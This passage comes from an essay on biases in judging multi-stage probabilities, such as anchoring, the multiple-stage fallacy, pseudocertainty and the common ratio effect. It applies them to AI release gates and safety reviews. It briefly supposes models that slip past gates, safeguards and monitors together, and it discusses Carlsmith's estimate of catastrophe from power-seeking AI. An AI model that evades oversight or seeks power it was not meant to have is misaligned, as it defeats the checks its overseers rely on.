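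Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring. People start from a number in front of them, such as the 90% for one draw, and don't move far enough from it. A launch that needs five independent approvals, each 90% likely, has a 59% chance of getting them all, but it will tend to feel more likely than that. People tend to make the opposite error with accumulated risk and underestimate it. If a company releases 20 models and each has an independent 2.3% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 37%, a figure that a committee reviewing one release at a time may never see.

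The same problem arises within a single release, because a model can be dangerous in several ways. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers, in their frameworks, tend to judge separately whether each risk is acceptable, and often don't explain how to combine the risks. With five independent risks of 2% each, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%.

Anchoring can lead people to underestimate safety as well as risk. If two independent gates each let a dangerous model through 20% of the time, it will pass both only 4% of the time, and someone anchored on the 20% will underestimate the protection they give together. *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems* (Gneezy, 1996) reports a similar error. People saw the probabilities for each step of a process that tended to drift upwards, and estimated its long-run results. Their estimates stayed close to the figures for a single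 step, so they underestimated the chance of eventual success.

Experience only partly improves people's estimates of combined probabilities. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching repeated draws. The students then estimated the chance of getting particular marbles from two boxes at once. Their estimates were too high by 18 percentage points on average, and by 17 after a second round of draws, though the students got better at ranking the combinations from less to more likely.

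A weighted average that leaned towards the lower probability predicted most of the students' answers better than multiplication did. Nilsson and colleagues gave the lower probability a weight of 0.8 and the higher one a weight of 0.2. In the earlier example, the full release had a 25% chance of passing the gate and an 80% chance of success after that, so the weighted average is 36%. The right answer is 20%, and anything above 25% is impossible because the release can't succeed unless the model passes the gate.

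Averaging can't fully explain why people overestimate conjunctions. Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, and that all of them lead to overestimates. But in a second experiment Nilsson and colleagues kept the probabilities of the single events available to people as they answered, and the overestimation shrank. A release memo could easily do the same by listing the probability of each stage, and it could also show the product.

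### The multiple-stage fallacy

Listing the stages and multiplying their probabilities avoids one error but can lead to another, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying these to get a total that is far too small.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. Trump won, but unlikely things happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low figure might have been reasonable at the time. The stronger evidence against the forecast came after Trump had passed four stages, when Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two and prediction markets put it at 74%. A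 candidate who has passed four of these stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities.

Yudkowsky lists two other sources of error. There may be routes to the outcome that skip some steps, and people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the reluctance with a statement whose true probability is 90%. If someone splits it into 24 steps and gives each a confident-sounding 95%, the product is 29%. Each step would need about 99.6% for the product to be 90%, and few people would be willing to assign a probability that high.

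The multiple-stage fallacy can also occur in a risk model for an AI release, where it makes the release look safer than it is. Suppose a release does serious harm only if the model has a harmful tendency, the gate misses it, the safeguards fail to contain it and the monitors fail to detect it in time. Multiplying a 30% chance for each gives a risk of 0.8%. But the checks can share blind spots, so a model that can get past the gate may well be good at getting past the safeguards and monitors too. If the chance of each of those last two failures is 70% once the gate has missed the problem, the risk is 4.4%, more than five times as high.

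Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains a well-known estimate of this kind. It gives six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures would raise the total to 12%. Carlsmith reported that low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

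Carlsmith also defends working in steps. When an argument has only one or two premises, readers can miss how many things have to happen, and some outcomes do require many conditions. A bias in the stepwise method also doesn't show that any other method is better. Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, and again as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and got about the same answer each time. Carlsmith acknowledged that this was a weak check, because someone who has spent months with six premises will find it hard to forget the numbers.

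Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His figures had been conditional all along, and he added that thinking through the steps helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go too smoothly. Businesses also use the method to predict what share of visitors will become customers, and he thinks it works much better there than guessing the overall share directly. But they have data on each step, which a company facing a new kind of model mostly lacks. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine surprising events vividly enough to update on them properly.

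The multiplication itself is sound, because the probability that A, B and C all happen is always the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given both. Yudkowsky advises never reasoning this way, and the Alignment Forum's article *multiple stage fallacy* quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". That goes well beyond what two examples can support, particularly since one of them didn't contain the main error. His warning about the inputs is much better supported, and it doesn't conflict with the marble experiments. People overestimate the probability of a chain when they combine the right probabilities by feel, and they underestimate it when they multiply correctly but set each probability too low.

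Long lists can also push an estimate up. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how this happens when someone lists many separate ways for a thing to happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a total risk of about 40%, but if the true figure is 1% each, the total is under 10%. A developer who wants to release a model therefore has a reason to list more safeguards, and a critic has a reason to list more ways around them, even if every item is real.

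## Experiments on two-stage choices

The release example takes its numbers from an experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia chose between a $30 option and a $45 option. Each of three groups saw a different version of the choice.

One group of 77 students chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. A second group of 85 faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would get the sure $30 or the 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage. A third group of 81 chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, with no stages.

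| Version | Students | Chose the $30 option | Chose the $45 option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first stage | 77 | 78% | 22% |
| Two-stage game, choice made in advance | 85 | 74% | 26% |
| Overall chances stated directly | 81 | 42% | 58% |

The students in the last two rows faced the same prizes with the same overall chances, but the share choosing $30 differed by 32 percentage points. For groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 18 to 46 points, so random differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The four-point gap between the top two rows could easily be random. Most students seem to have treated the two-stage game as if they had already reached the second stage.

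With the 1992 weights, prospect theory predicts a switch only for people to whom the $30 is worth between 61% and 90% as much as the $45. Those who value the two prizes almost equally will take the better chance of $30 in every version, and those who care a great deal about the extra $15 will always choose the $45. Judging by the figures, at least about a third of the students would have answered the last two versions differently.

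Tversky and Kahneman told each group of students that one participant in ten, picked at random beforehand, would play for money, so nobody was guaranteed $30. A student in the first group was choosing between a 10% chance of $30 and an 8% chance of $45. Most of the third group chose the $45 when offered low odds of this kind, yet 78% of the first group took the $30. They apparently ignored the payment lottery, just as the second group ignored the first stage of the game.

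All the students chose before any draw took place, so the timing of the choice can't explain the gap between the two-stage game and the directly stated chances. The gap must come from a failure of frame independence, of reduction, or of both. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to the framing. Someone who rejects reduction could attribute it to the extra draw instead, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

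### When people drop the first stage

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people evaluate a decision conditionally when every option leads to the same outcome in some state of the world, and the probabilities stated for the other outcomes assume that this state does not occur. In the game, every player who is eliminated at the first stage gets nothing, and the 80% applies only to players who reach the second stage.

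A release gate meets both conditions. A model that fails the gate earns the company nothing under either plan. And someone who forecasts an 80% chance of success for a full release is naturally thinking of a model that has passed, since the company would not release one that failed.

The experiments match a release decision less closely when failure costs more under one plan than the other, for instance because the company has reserved computing capacity for a full release. Failure then affects the comparison between the plans, and a committee might be less likely to ignore it, although none of these experiments tested that. The other condition, that the choice is presented in two stages, depends on how the memo is written. A memo that gives the full release a 20% chance of success, including the chance of passing the gate, no longer presents two stages.

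In the laboratory, the experimenter also tells people the chance of getting through the first stage. A release committee may have no such figure, and its members are probably even more likely to leave that chance out of their reasoning if nobody has written it down. This is a guess about committees, because the 85 students given the two-stage game in 1981 were all told that their chance of reaching the second stage was 25%.

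### A virus, a vaccine and a blocked route

The same thing happened with losses. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about an epidemic in which one response meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. Most preferred the 80% chance. But when the choice was between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100, most preferred the 10% chance.

In another version, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a probability of 10%. If it did, 75 people would certainly die under one programme, and under the other there was an 80% chance that 100 would die. The overall chances of these losses were again 10% and 8%, but people answered as they had when the 75 deaths were certain. They therefore leaned towards the programme with the higher expected number of deaths, 8 rather than 7.5. Tversky and Kahneman reported only the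 direction of these preferences, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect was.

In the virus version, the disease already has one cause or the other and people don't know which, so there is no first round that a player must survive. Many safety plans have this form. A plan might begin, "If the model turns out to be able to design a pathogen," although the model already has or lacks that ability when the team writes the sentence. If people treat such a plan as they treated the epidemic, they will judge the options as though they had already learned that the model has the ability.

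Tversky and Kahneman also describe an unpublished study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein about a hypothetical vaccine. The vaccine cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. Some people read that it worked in half of all cases. Others read that two equally likely strains caused the disease, with identical symptoms, and that the vaccine gave full protection against one and none against the other. People found the vaccine more attractive under the second description, although it left them with the same 10% risk.

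An AI safeguard can also be described in both ways. Suppose a model has two routes to serious misuse, each with a 10% chance of being exploited, and at most one of them will be. One safeguard blocks the first route completely and leaves the second open. Another stops half of the misuse on each route. Either safeguard leaves a 10% risk, but the vaccine study suggests that a committee would prefer the complete block, especially if it were described as eliminating the first route.

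The complete block may be worth less because, unlike viruses, people who want to misuse a model can change their plans. If half of the risk from the blocked route moves to the open one, the total risk is 15%. The partial safeguard also has a weakness, since a determined user will keep trying until something gets through. Describing a risk as "eliminated" leaves out both problems.

Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about insurance. A policy that covers fire but not flood can look like full protection against fire or a partial reduction in the risk of losing property. They suspected that people buy insurance partly to stop worrying, and a complete guarantee against a named danger relieves worry well even when other dangers remain.

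### The 1979 game and its replication

Kahneman and Tversky had already used a two-stage game in the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory. It too had a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game began, players had to choose whether the second stage would give them 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. The sums were hypothetical but large, since a typical household's net income was about 3,000 a month. Of 141 people, 78% chose the certain 3,000. When people chose between the same overall odds without stages, a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 4,000.

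In July and August 2019, an international team put 17 of the 1979 problems, including the two-stage game, to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, adjusting the amounts of money to local incomes. Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument on comparing answers to pairs of problems. The team tested 13 of these pairs, and 12 gave the same result in the combined sample as in 1979.

The pair that failed tested the reflection effect rather than two-stage choice. The reflection effect is the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. One problem offered a 20% chance of winning 4,000 or a 25% chance of winning 3,000, and the other had the same figures as losses. In 2019 people split almost evenly on both problems, so they had no preference between the gains that could reverse for the losses.

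But the gain problem in that pair is also the one-stage version of the two-stage game. In 1979, 65% of people chose the 20% chance of 4,000, and in 2019 only 51% did. Choices in the game and its one-stage version still differed in the original direction in all 19 countries, and the size of the difference didn't vary significantly between countries. The result was weaker than in 1979, when the majority switched from one option to the other. In 2019, people were evenly split in the one-stage version, and a majority chose the sure 3,000 in the two-stage game.

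The 2019 participants fell into two groups, which answered somewhat differently. Among the 1,070 recruited through a paid online platform, answers to both the two-stage game and its one-stage version leaned the opposite way from 1979. This is hard to reconcile with the results by country, because 86% of the American participants came from that platform and the comparison also held in the United States. The size of the effect may depend a good deal on who answers.

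These experiments also have a limit that a larger sample would not remove. In the 2019 survey, people were told they had to decide before knowing the outcome of the first level, and were then asked what they "would choose in the second level". The 1981 version began the choice with "If you reach the second stage". Both wordings prompt people to imagine being past the first stage. The results are good evidence that people do so when prompted, but much weaker evidence about what they do without a prompt.

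### Choosing before the gate or after it

A company can fix its launch plan before the safety review or decide once the model has passed. Tversky and Kahneman never had people choose after surviving the first stage, so their results don't show whether the timing of the choice matters. Cubitt and colleagues included this condition in their 1998 experiment, which used real money and was designed to test each principle of dynamic choice without assuming any of the others.

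That precaution matters because experimenters often save money by asking many questions and paying out on one drawn at random, which makes each question the second stage of a lottery. The answers then depend on how people treat stages, which is what the experiment is meant to test. The one-in-ten payment in the 1981 experiment has the same flaw.

Timing independence was the principle that failed in 1998. Hopfensitz and van Winden (2008), in *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions*, describe the pattern behind that result. People who chose before the first stage took somewhat more risk than people who had no first stage, and people who chose after surviving it took somewhat less. Neither group differed significantly from the group with no first stage, but the two differed significantly from each other.

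These results are consistent with each other, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50% of people with no first stage take the gamble, compared with 60% of those who choose in advance and 40% of those who choose afterwards. With 100 people in each group, the 10-point gaps between the first group and the other two could easily be due to chance, but the 20-point gap between those two very probably isn't.

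It also shows how the timing result can fit with Tversky and Kahneman's. If people ignored the first stage completely, they would choose the same option in advance, afterwards and with no first stage, and timing independence would hold. The 1981 students came close to this, because those who chose in advance were only four percentage points more likely to gamble than those with no first stage. That difference is in the same direction as the one in 1998, and the true difference could be as large as 17 points. So perhaps people who choose in advance ignore most of the first stage but not all of it, and people who have just survived it become a little more cautious. Nobody in 1981 chose after surviving the first stage, so that experiment could not have detected the added caution.

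Some disagreement remains about where people switch. The large gap in 1981 was between two descriptions of a choice made in advance, whereas Cubitt and colleagues reported that choices made in advance differed from choices made later. A company could be prone to both effects, in which case its plan would depend on how the memo described the gate and would also tend to be bolder than the decision the same people would make on the day the model passed. The evidence comes from experiments on students with small prizes, and no participant was responsible for anyone else's safety.

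Hey and Paradiso measured how much people would pay for gambles rather than which gambles they would choose. They recruited 40 students and auctioned three gambles, each in three versions. In the first version, the player made a choice after the first draw. In the second, the player had to fix that choice beforehand. In the third, the player made a single choice between two plans, with no sequence. A counter on the screen rose from zero, and each student pressed a key when it reached the most they would pay. At the end, one of the nine auctions took effect, and its highest bidder paid the second-highest bid to play the gamble.

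| Plans available | Higher expected payout | Average bid, choosing after the draw | Average bid, choice fixed in advance | Average bid, no sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of £4 or 24% chance of £12 | £2.88 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% chance of £4 or 48% chance of £7 | £3.36 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| 30% chance of £4 or 6% chance of £40 | £2.40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

The students bid 42% to 48% less when they had to fix the choice in advance than when they could make it later, although they would have learned nothing useful by waiting. This is a large violation of timing independence. The other two versions did not differ significantly.

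The amounts are hard to believe. Students bid an average of £7.77 for a gamble worth at most £2.40, which suggests that many got carried away or did not understand the auction. The test statistics also imply only 20 bids for each version. Overbidding would presumably have affected all three versions, so the ranking may still be right. Hey and Paradiso thought that people might be unsure what they would want later, or might simply like to put decisions off. A release committee could be similarly reluctant to sign a plan early, even when it expects to learn nothing by waiting.

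### Whether surviving changes the choice

The 1998 results were tentative evidence that people become more cautious after surviving a risk. In December 2004, Cubitt and colleagues tested whether past risks affect later choices, with 377 participants, most of them students. Each participant made at most one paid choice, between a sure £8 and an 80% chance of £14.

Of these, 48 made the choice straight away. Another 162 first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, knowing that six of them would end the game with no prize. The other 167 had to pick six different squares one after another, knowing that only one of the eight would end the game. The chance of survival was 25% in both cases, because in the longer version the six chances multiply to:

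7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/8

The longer version was meant to provoke stronger emotions. Each pick was more dangerous than the one before, and Cubitt and colleagues expected people who got through all six to feel luckier than people who got through one.

Having to survive earlier picks made no detectable difference to how often people took the gamble. Of those who chose straight away, 56% took it, compared with 48% of the 50 who survived one pick and 52% of the 46 who survived six. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, only 4 of the 144 who had chosen mentioned anything that had happened earlier. One of these wrote, "I don't believe I'm lucky enough to get it right twice".

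In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53% of participants preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, and 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. This is a strong common ratio effect, so the participants were not unusually consistent. Machina's theory suggests that the survivors should have judged their options by the overall chances at the start. If they had, far more of them would have gambled than in the group that chose straight away, but slightly fewer did.

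With 96 survivors, the experiment can rule out a rise of more than about 11 percentage points in the share of gamblers, but not a fall of 20 points. It is therefore strong evidence against Machina's account as a description of behaviour, and weak evidence against the extra caution seen in 1998. The players also learned nothing about the later gamble by surviving the squares. A team whose model has just passed a safety review has learned something about the model and may be more confident in its own judgement, so its choice could change for reasons that this experiment deliberately excluded.

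### A shared risk of losing everything

Hopfensitz and van Winden let people decide how much to risk. They gave 192 students at the University of Amsterdam €15 each to divide between a safe project, which returned the money unchanged, and a risky one, which had an equal chance of paying back two and a half times the stake or nothing. Most of the students also faced a one-in-three chance, settled by the roll of a die, of losing everything from both projects. What varied was when they rolled it. (The figures below leave out students who lost everything before they could invest.)

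| When the students rolled for the shared risk | Students | Average share put in the risky project | Put in everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared risk | 37 | 52% | 5% |
| Before investing | 48 | 61% | 23% |
| After investing, before the risky project's result | 39 | 66% | 23% |
| After the risky project's result | 42 | 62% | about 23% |

The third row corresponds to the two-stage game, because the students had to decide before they knew whether they would survive. The isolation effect predicts that they would ignore the shared risk and invest as much as the students who didn't face one, but they invested 27% more. The three groups that faced the shared risk did not differ significantly from one another, so timing independence held. Both results are the opposite of those from 1998.

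One explanation is that students could split their money, and most did, whereas other experiments offer only two options. A release committee can often choose how many users to admit, so the design that allows splitting is in one respect closer to its situation.

Hopfensitz and van Winden suspected instead that asking students about anxiety, hope and irritation just before they invested may have stirred up the feelings the questions were meant to measure. Students who were about to roll for the shared risk reported more hope than those who faced none, and more hopeful students in both groups invested more. The researchers then tested 151 other students, either without those questions or with €30 instead of €15. Without the questions, students invested 58% whether or not they faced a shared risk at the end. With €30, they invested 53% when they faced no shared risk and 55% when they did.

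Those extra sessions did not include the condition in which the isolation effect had failed, so the evidence for that failure is a comparison of 39 students with 37, all of whom had just been thinking about how they felt. This result gives a reason to doubt that people always ignore a shared first stage, but it is too weak to outweigh the larger experiments in which most people did ignore it.

The students who did respond to the shared risk made riskier choices. Similarly, in the 1981 experiment, most people chose the $45 when the chances were stated directly. Reminding a committee that its model may fail the gate could therefore lead it to accept more risk when deciding what happens if the model passes.

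### Different people break different principles

Most of these experiments compared different groups of people, so they can't show whether the same person breaks several principles. In *When Allais meets Ulysses*, Nebout and Dubois (2014) gave each participant multi-stage problems with varying probabilities and prizes.

The probabilities had an important influence on whether people violated reduction and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency requires people to carry out the plan they would have made at the start, and is closely related to timing independence. The size of the prizes mattered more for what Nebout and Dubois call consequentialism, which here means much the same as separability. This may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since changing the probabilities or prizes may change which principle fails.

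More than a quarter of the participants satisfied the independence axiom but broke two of the dynamic principles. This is possible because two violations can cancel out. Suppose a manager prefers a sure 30 to an 80% chance of 45, both with no gate and after passing one. If asked before the gate, the manager plans to take the chance of 45, which breaks timing independence. If shown the overall chances as a one-stage gamble, the manager chooses the 30 again, so frame independence or reduction has also failed. The manager would appear consistent on a questionnaire containing only the choice with no gate and the one-stage gamble, even though the company would get a different release depending on when it asked.

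The experiments described so far all gave people exact odds. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) used a version of a well-known problem in which people bet on the colour of a ball without knowing the full mix of colours in the urn. Participants chose once before and once after receiving a signal. Most of those who did not dislike unknown odds satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Most of those who did dislike them violated at least one, and they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency. They tended to look at the situation afresh after the signal instead of holding to their earlier choice. A release gate is more like this experiment than the earlier ones, because its odds are not known exactly.

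People also depart from their plans when they invest their own money. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) combined brokerage records with a series of experiments. People typically planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but they ended up stopping early after gains and continuing after losses. More of them were willing to start taking the risk if they could commit to their original plan.

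These investors had already won or lost something when they departed from their plans, unlike the students who picked squares and survived, who had not yet gained or lost anything. A release that expands over several months resembles the investors' situation more closely, because each stage brings new customers or new incidents before the next decision. A company that plans to stop expanding at the first serious incident may find that harder than it expected, although Heimer and colleagues studied people trading for themselves, not companies releasing products.

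## Whether the effect is real, and whether it is a mistake

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently. Most experiments on the common ratio effect record one answer per question, so someone who seems to have switched preferences may only have made an error. Economists have argued since at least the 1990s about how much of the effect comes from such errors.

### How random error can imitate the effect

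Suppose a manager follows expected utility theory and, once a model has passed its gate, values the limited release at 10 and the full release at 9. If the model has only a 25% chance of passing, both values are divided by four beforehand. The manager also misjudges the difference in value between the plans by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Situation | Limited release | Full release | Gap | Chance of choosing the limited release |
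|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10 | 9 | 1 | 84% |
| 25% gate | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 60% |

The manager prefers the limited release in both rows. The gate narrows the gap between the two plans but doesn't reduce the manager's errors in comparing them, so the manager is more likely to pick the plan they like less. In an experiment with many such managers, the share choosing the sure option would fall from 84% to 60%, and some would seem to have changed their minds.

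Errors can even reverse the majority choice in a group with mixed preferences. In the appendix to *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) imagine a population in which two-thirds prefer a sure option and one-third a gamble. Nobody errs when the odds are high. When the odds are low, the cautious two-thirds find the options so similar that they guess, while the others still choose correctly. The share choosing the safer option falls from two-thirds to one-third, although nobody's preferences violate expected utility.

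That case is extreme, because the cautious people go from never erring to guessing. Suppose instead that errors are equally large in both choices, favour neither option, and are more often small than large. A person who never errs without a gate will then still choose correctly at least 62.5% of the time behind a 25% gate, so the share choosing the safer option can't fall below 62.5% of its original level. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiment, 80% chose the sure 3,000 pounds, so at least 50% should have chosen the 25% chance of 3,000, but only 35% did. Errors of this kind therefore explain the original result poorly, though larger errors at low odds could still produce it.

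### Asking for prices instead of choices

To avoid this problem, McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) asked people for valuations. In a task of this kind, a person might first name the certain sum they would value as much as an 80% chance of 45, and then the prize for which a 25% chance would be as good as a 20% chance of 45. Anyone who obeys expected utility should give the same answer to both questions. If errors raise answers as much as they lower them, they cancel in the averages, and any remaining difference reflects a preference.

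The online experiment, with 900 participants, found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect implies. McGranaghan and colleagues used the same participants' ordinary choices to show how errors could produce the effect in people without that preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations have their own bias. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the payoff and, without errors, they answer 28.8 in both tasks. Then suppose an error raises or lowers the utility of an option by 0.3, with equal probability. In the task with a guaranteed sum, the answers become 32.1 and 25.7, which average 28.9. In the low-odds task, the utilities are a quarter as large, so the same error matters four times as much. The answers become 43.1 and 17.4, which average 30.2, so the averages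 differ between tasks even though the preference is the same.

In this example the bias exaggerates the common ratio effect, which the 2022 appendix had already identified as the usual direction when utility has this shape and errors are equally large. If a test is biased towards finding an effect and finds none, the bias makes that result stronger evidence against the effect. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove more generally that, with enough freedom in the size of the errors and the curvature of utility, almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility.

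One can avoid the curvature problem by counting how many people name a higher figure in each task and ignoring the size of the difference. McGranaghan and colleagues also proposed this test. It works if a person's errors in the two tasks are independent and equally likely to go either way around the same true value, but some patterns of correlated errors can bias it in either direction.

Prices and choices also may not measure the same thing. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that people's answers differed systematically depending on whether they chose between options, priced them or rated how happy they would be with them. A release committee usually has to choose, so a result that appears only in prices, or only in choices, may not apply to its decisions.

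### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a choice-based test that detects the common ratio effect only if a majority prefers the sure option at high odds and a majority prefers the gamble at low odds. Errors that favour neither option can shrink a majority but can't reverse it. The manager in the table counts as consistent under this test, because 84% and 60% are majorities for the same option.

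They applied the test to 143 experimental designs that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, had collected from 39 articles. How common the effect looks depends on the criterion:

| Criterion for the effect | Designs showing the effect | Designs showing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant excess of one kind of switch over the other | 59% | 10% |
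| Majority switches | 41% | 7% |

The effect appears in 79% of the designs by the loosest criterion, which counts any fall in the share choosing the safer option. In the data McGranaghan and colleagues reported in 2024, the effect appears in 10% of cases under the majority test, and its reverse appears in another 10%.

The majority test can wrongly reject expected utility when the data come from groups. In the imagined population of cautious and bold people, the majority switches although nobody has inconsistent preferences. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's proofs apply to a single chooser, or to a group with enough preferences in common to be treated as one. Most experiments on the effect report only the share of a group that made each choice, and people clearly differ in how much risk they like.

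McGranaghan and colleagues' allowance for errors has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real violations of expected utility. They showed that some mixture of people who obey expected utility but make errors could produce most of the 143 results. But when Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choosers who followed prospect theory, only 3 of 10,000 simulations gave results that such errors could not produce. The majority test correctly rejected expected utility in 9,727 of the simulations. Showing that errors could explain most of the 143 results is therefore weak evidence that people obey expected utility.

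Having the same person choose repeatedly avoids both problems. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose 11 times between the two gambles in each of 18 pairs, and timed every choice. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Suppose that, among choices made within t seconds, a student chose option A at least as often as option B for every value of t, and more often for some value. Then any model in a very broad class that fits both the choices and the timings must assign A the higher utility, whatever form the errors take.

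The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and many students truly preferred the sure option at high odds and the gamble at low odds. Because the method compares each person only with themselves, a mixture of cautious and bold people can't explain this result. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that the earlier data had not settled whether people have these preferences, but the new data show that some do.

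### Where the effect appears

Of the 143 designs, 48 used the 1979 probabilities, which multiply both chances by 0.25. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested 20 combinations of probabilities on 2,102 people. The effect appeared when they multiplied the chances by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and was strongest at 0.1. It disappeared at 0.5 and 0.8. Valuations and choices gave the same overall pattern, so the team that reported no systematic effect in 2024 now reports one at the smaller factors.

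In a release decision, the factor is the chance that the model passes the gate. The 2026 results therefore suggest a distortion when a model is unlikely to pass, and little or none when it has at least an even chance. At many release gates the chance is probably at least even, since developers seldom abandon a model that fails. For a committee that must commit to a date or a contract, the factor is the chance that the model passes in time, which could be much lower.

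These results also conflict with prospect theory's standard weights. In one task with a factor of 0.8, participants chose a prize so that an 80% chance of winning it would be as good as a certain $24. They then chose a prize so that a 64% chance of winning it would be as good as an 80% chance of $24. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts answers of about $42 and $30, but participants' two answers hardly differed on average. The same parameters predicted that a committee would switch plans behind a 95% gate, which is now hard to believe.

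Whether the effect appears also depends on the payoffs. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied one set of prospect theory preferences to 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities and found the common ratio effect in only 383, about a tenth. In all 383, the sure amount was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the expected value of the gamble. The release example is in this range, because the sure 30 is 0.83 times the full release's expected value of 36. If one plan is far better than the other, a taste for certainty won't change the choice. When the plans are close, a switch costs the company little in expected revenue, but it could still matter a great deal to people outside the company if the full release exposes them to more harm.

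Blavatskyy and colleagues found signs that stakes matter too. Larger prizes were associated with fewer common ratio choices in experiments with real money, but with slightly more in hypothetical ones. The real-money result is not statistically significant after accounting for similarities between experiments in the same country. It is still a reason to be cautious about using people's answers about large imaginary sums to predict decisions about a release worth millions.

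### How far the criticism reaches pseudocertainty

The argument about errors depends on the gap between the options being smaller at low odds. In the pseudocertainty effect, the odds stay the same and only the description changes, so this argument can't explain a difference in choices. If random error were the only cause, the manager in the table would choose the limited release 60% of the time whether a memo described two stages or gave the overall chances, provided the manager took the gate into account in both cases.

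It can contribute to one, however, if the two-stage description leads people to ignore the gate. A manager who ignores it sees a gap of 1 and chooses the limited release 84% of the time. When shown the overall chances, the same manager sees a gap of 0.25 and chooses the limited release only 60% of the time. The description then changes the manager's choices even though the manager gives no extra weight to certainty.

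This possibility would reverse the usual advice, which is to state the overall chances because a two-stage description misleads people who overvalue certainty. If people instead obey expected utility but make errors, ignoring the gate is harmless and makes the better plan easier to recognise, while stating only the overall chances leads to more wrong choices. Showing a committee both descriptions would at least reveal whether its choice depends on the description.

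The classic experiments don't fully separate the two explanations. In 1981, 74% of students chose the $30 option in the two-stage game and 42% chose it when they saw the overall chances. If students ignored the gate and made simple errors of the kind described earlier, the lower figure should have been at least 46%. With groups of about 80 students, 42% is too close to 46% to rule out this explanation. The 1979 results are harder to explain this way, because the share fell from 78% to 35%, well below the minimum of 49%. Errors can much more easily explain the even split in the one-stage version of the 19-country replication.

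In Blavatskyy and colleagues' survey, the common ratio pattern was about 21 percentage points less likely when experimenters presented the gambles in stages or as frequencies instead of simple probabilities. Ignoring a shared stage would have this effect, because people would answer the low-odds question as they answered the high-odds one. But they should then choose the safer option both times, and the share doing so rose by only about 3 points, while the share choosing the gamble both times rose by about 15. The survey also combines the staged and frequency presentations, so it gives only weak, indirect support to the idea that people ignore a shared stage.

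People don't always ignore what two options share, either. The commentary *The Limited Value of Replicating Classic Patterns of Prospect Theory* describes an example from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum:

| Pair | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% chance of $110, 10% of $44, 10% of $40 | 80% chance of $110, 10% of $96, 10% of $10 |
| Second | 80% chance of $96, 10% of $44, 10% of $40 | 90% chance of $96, 10% of $10 |

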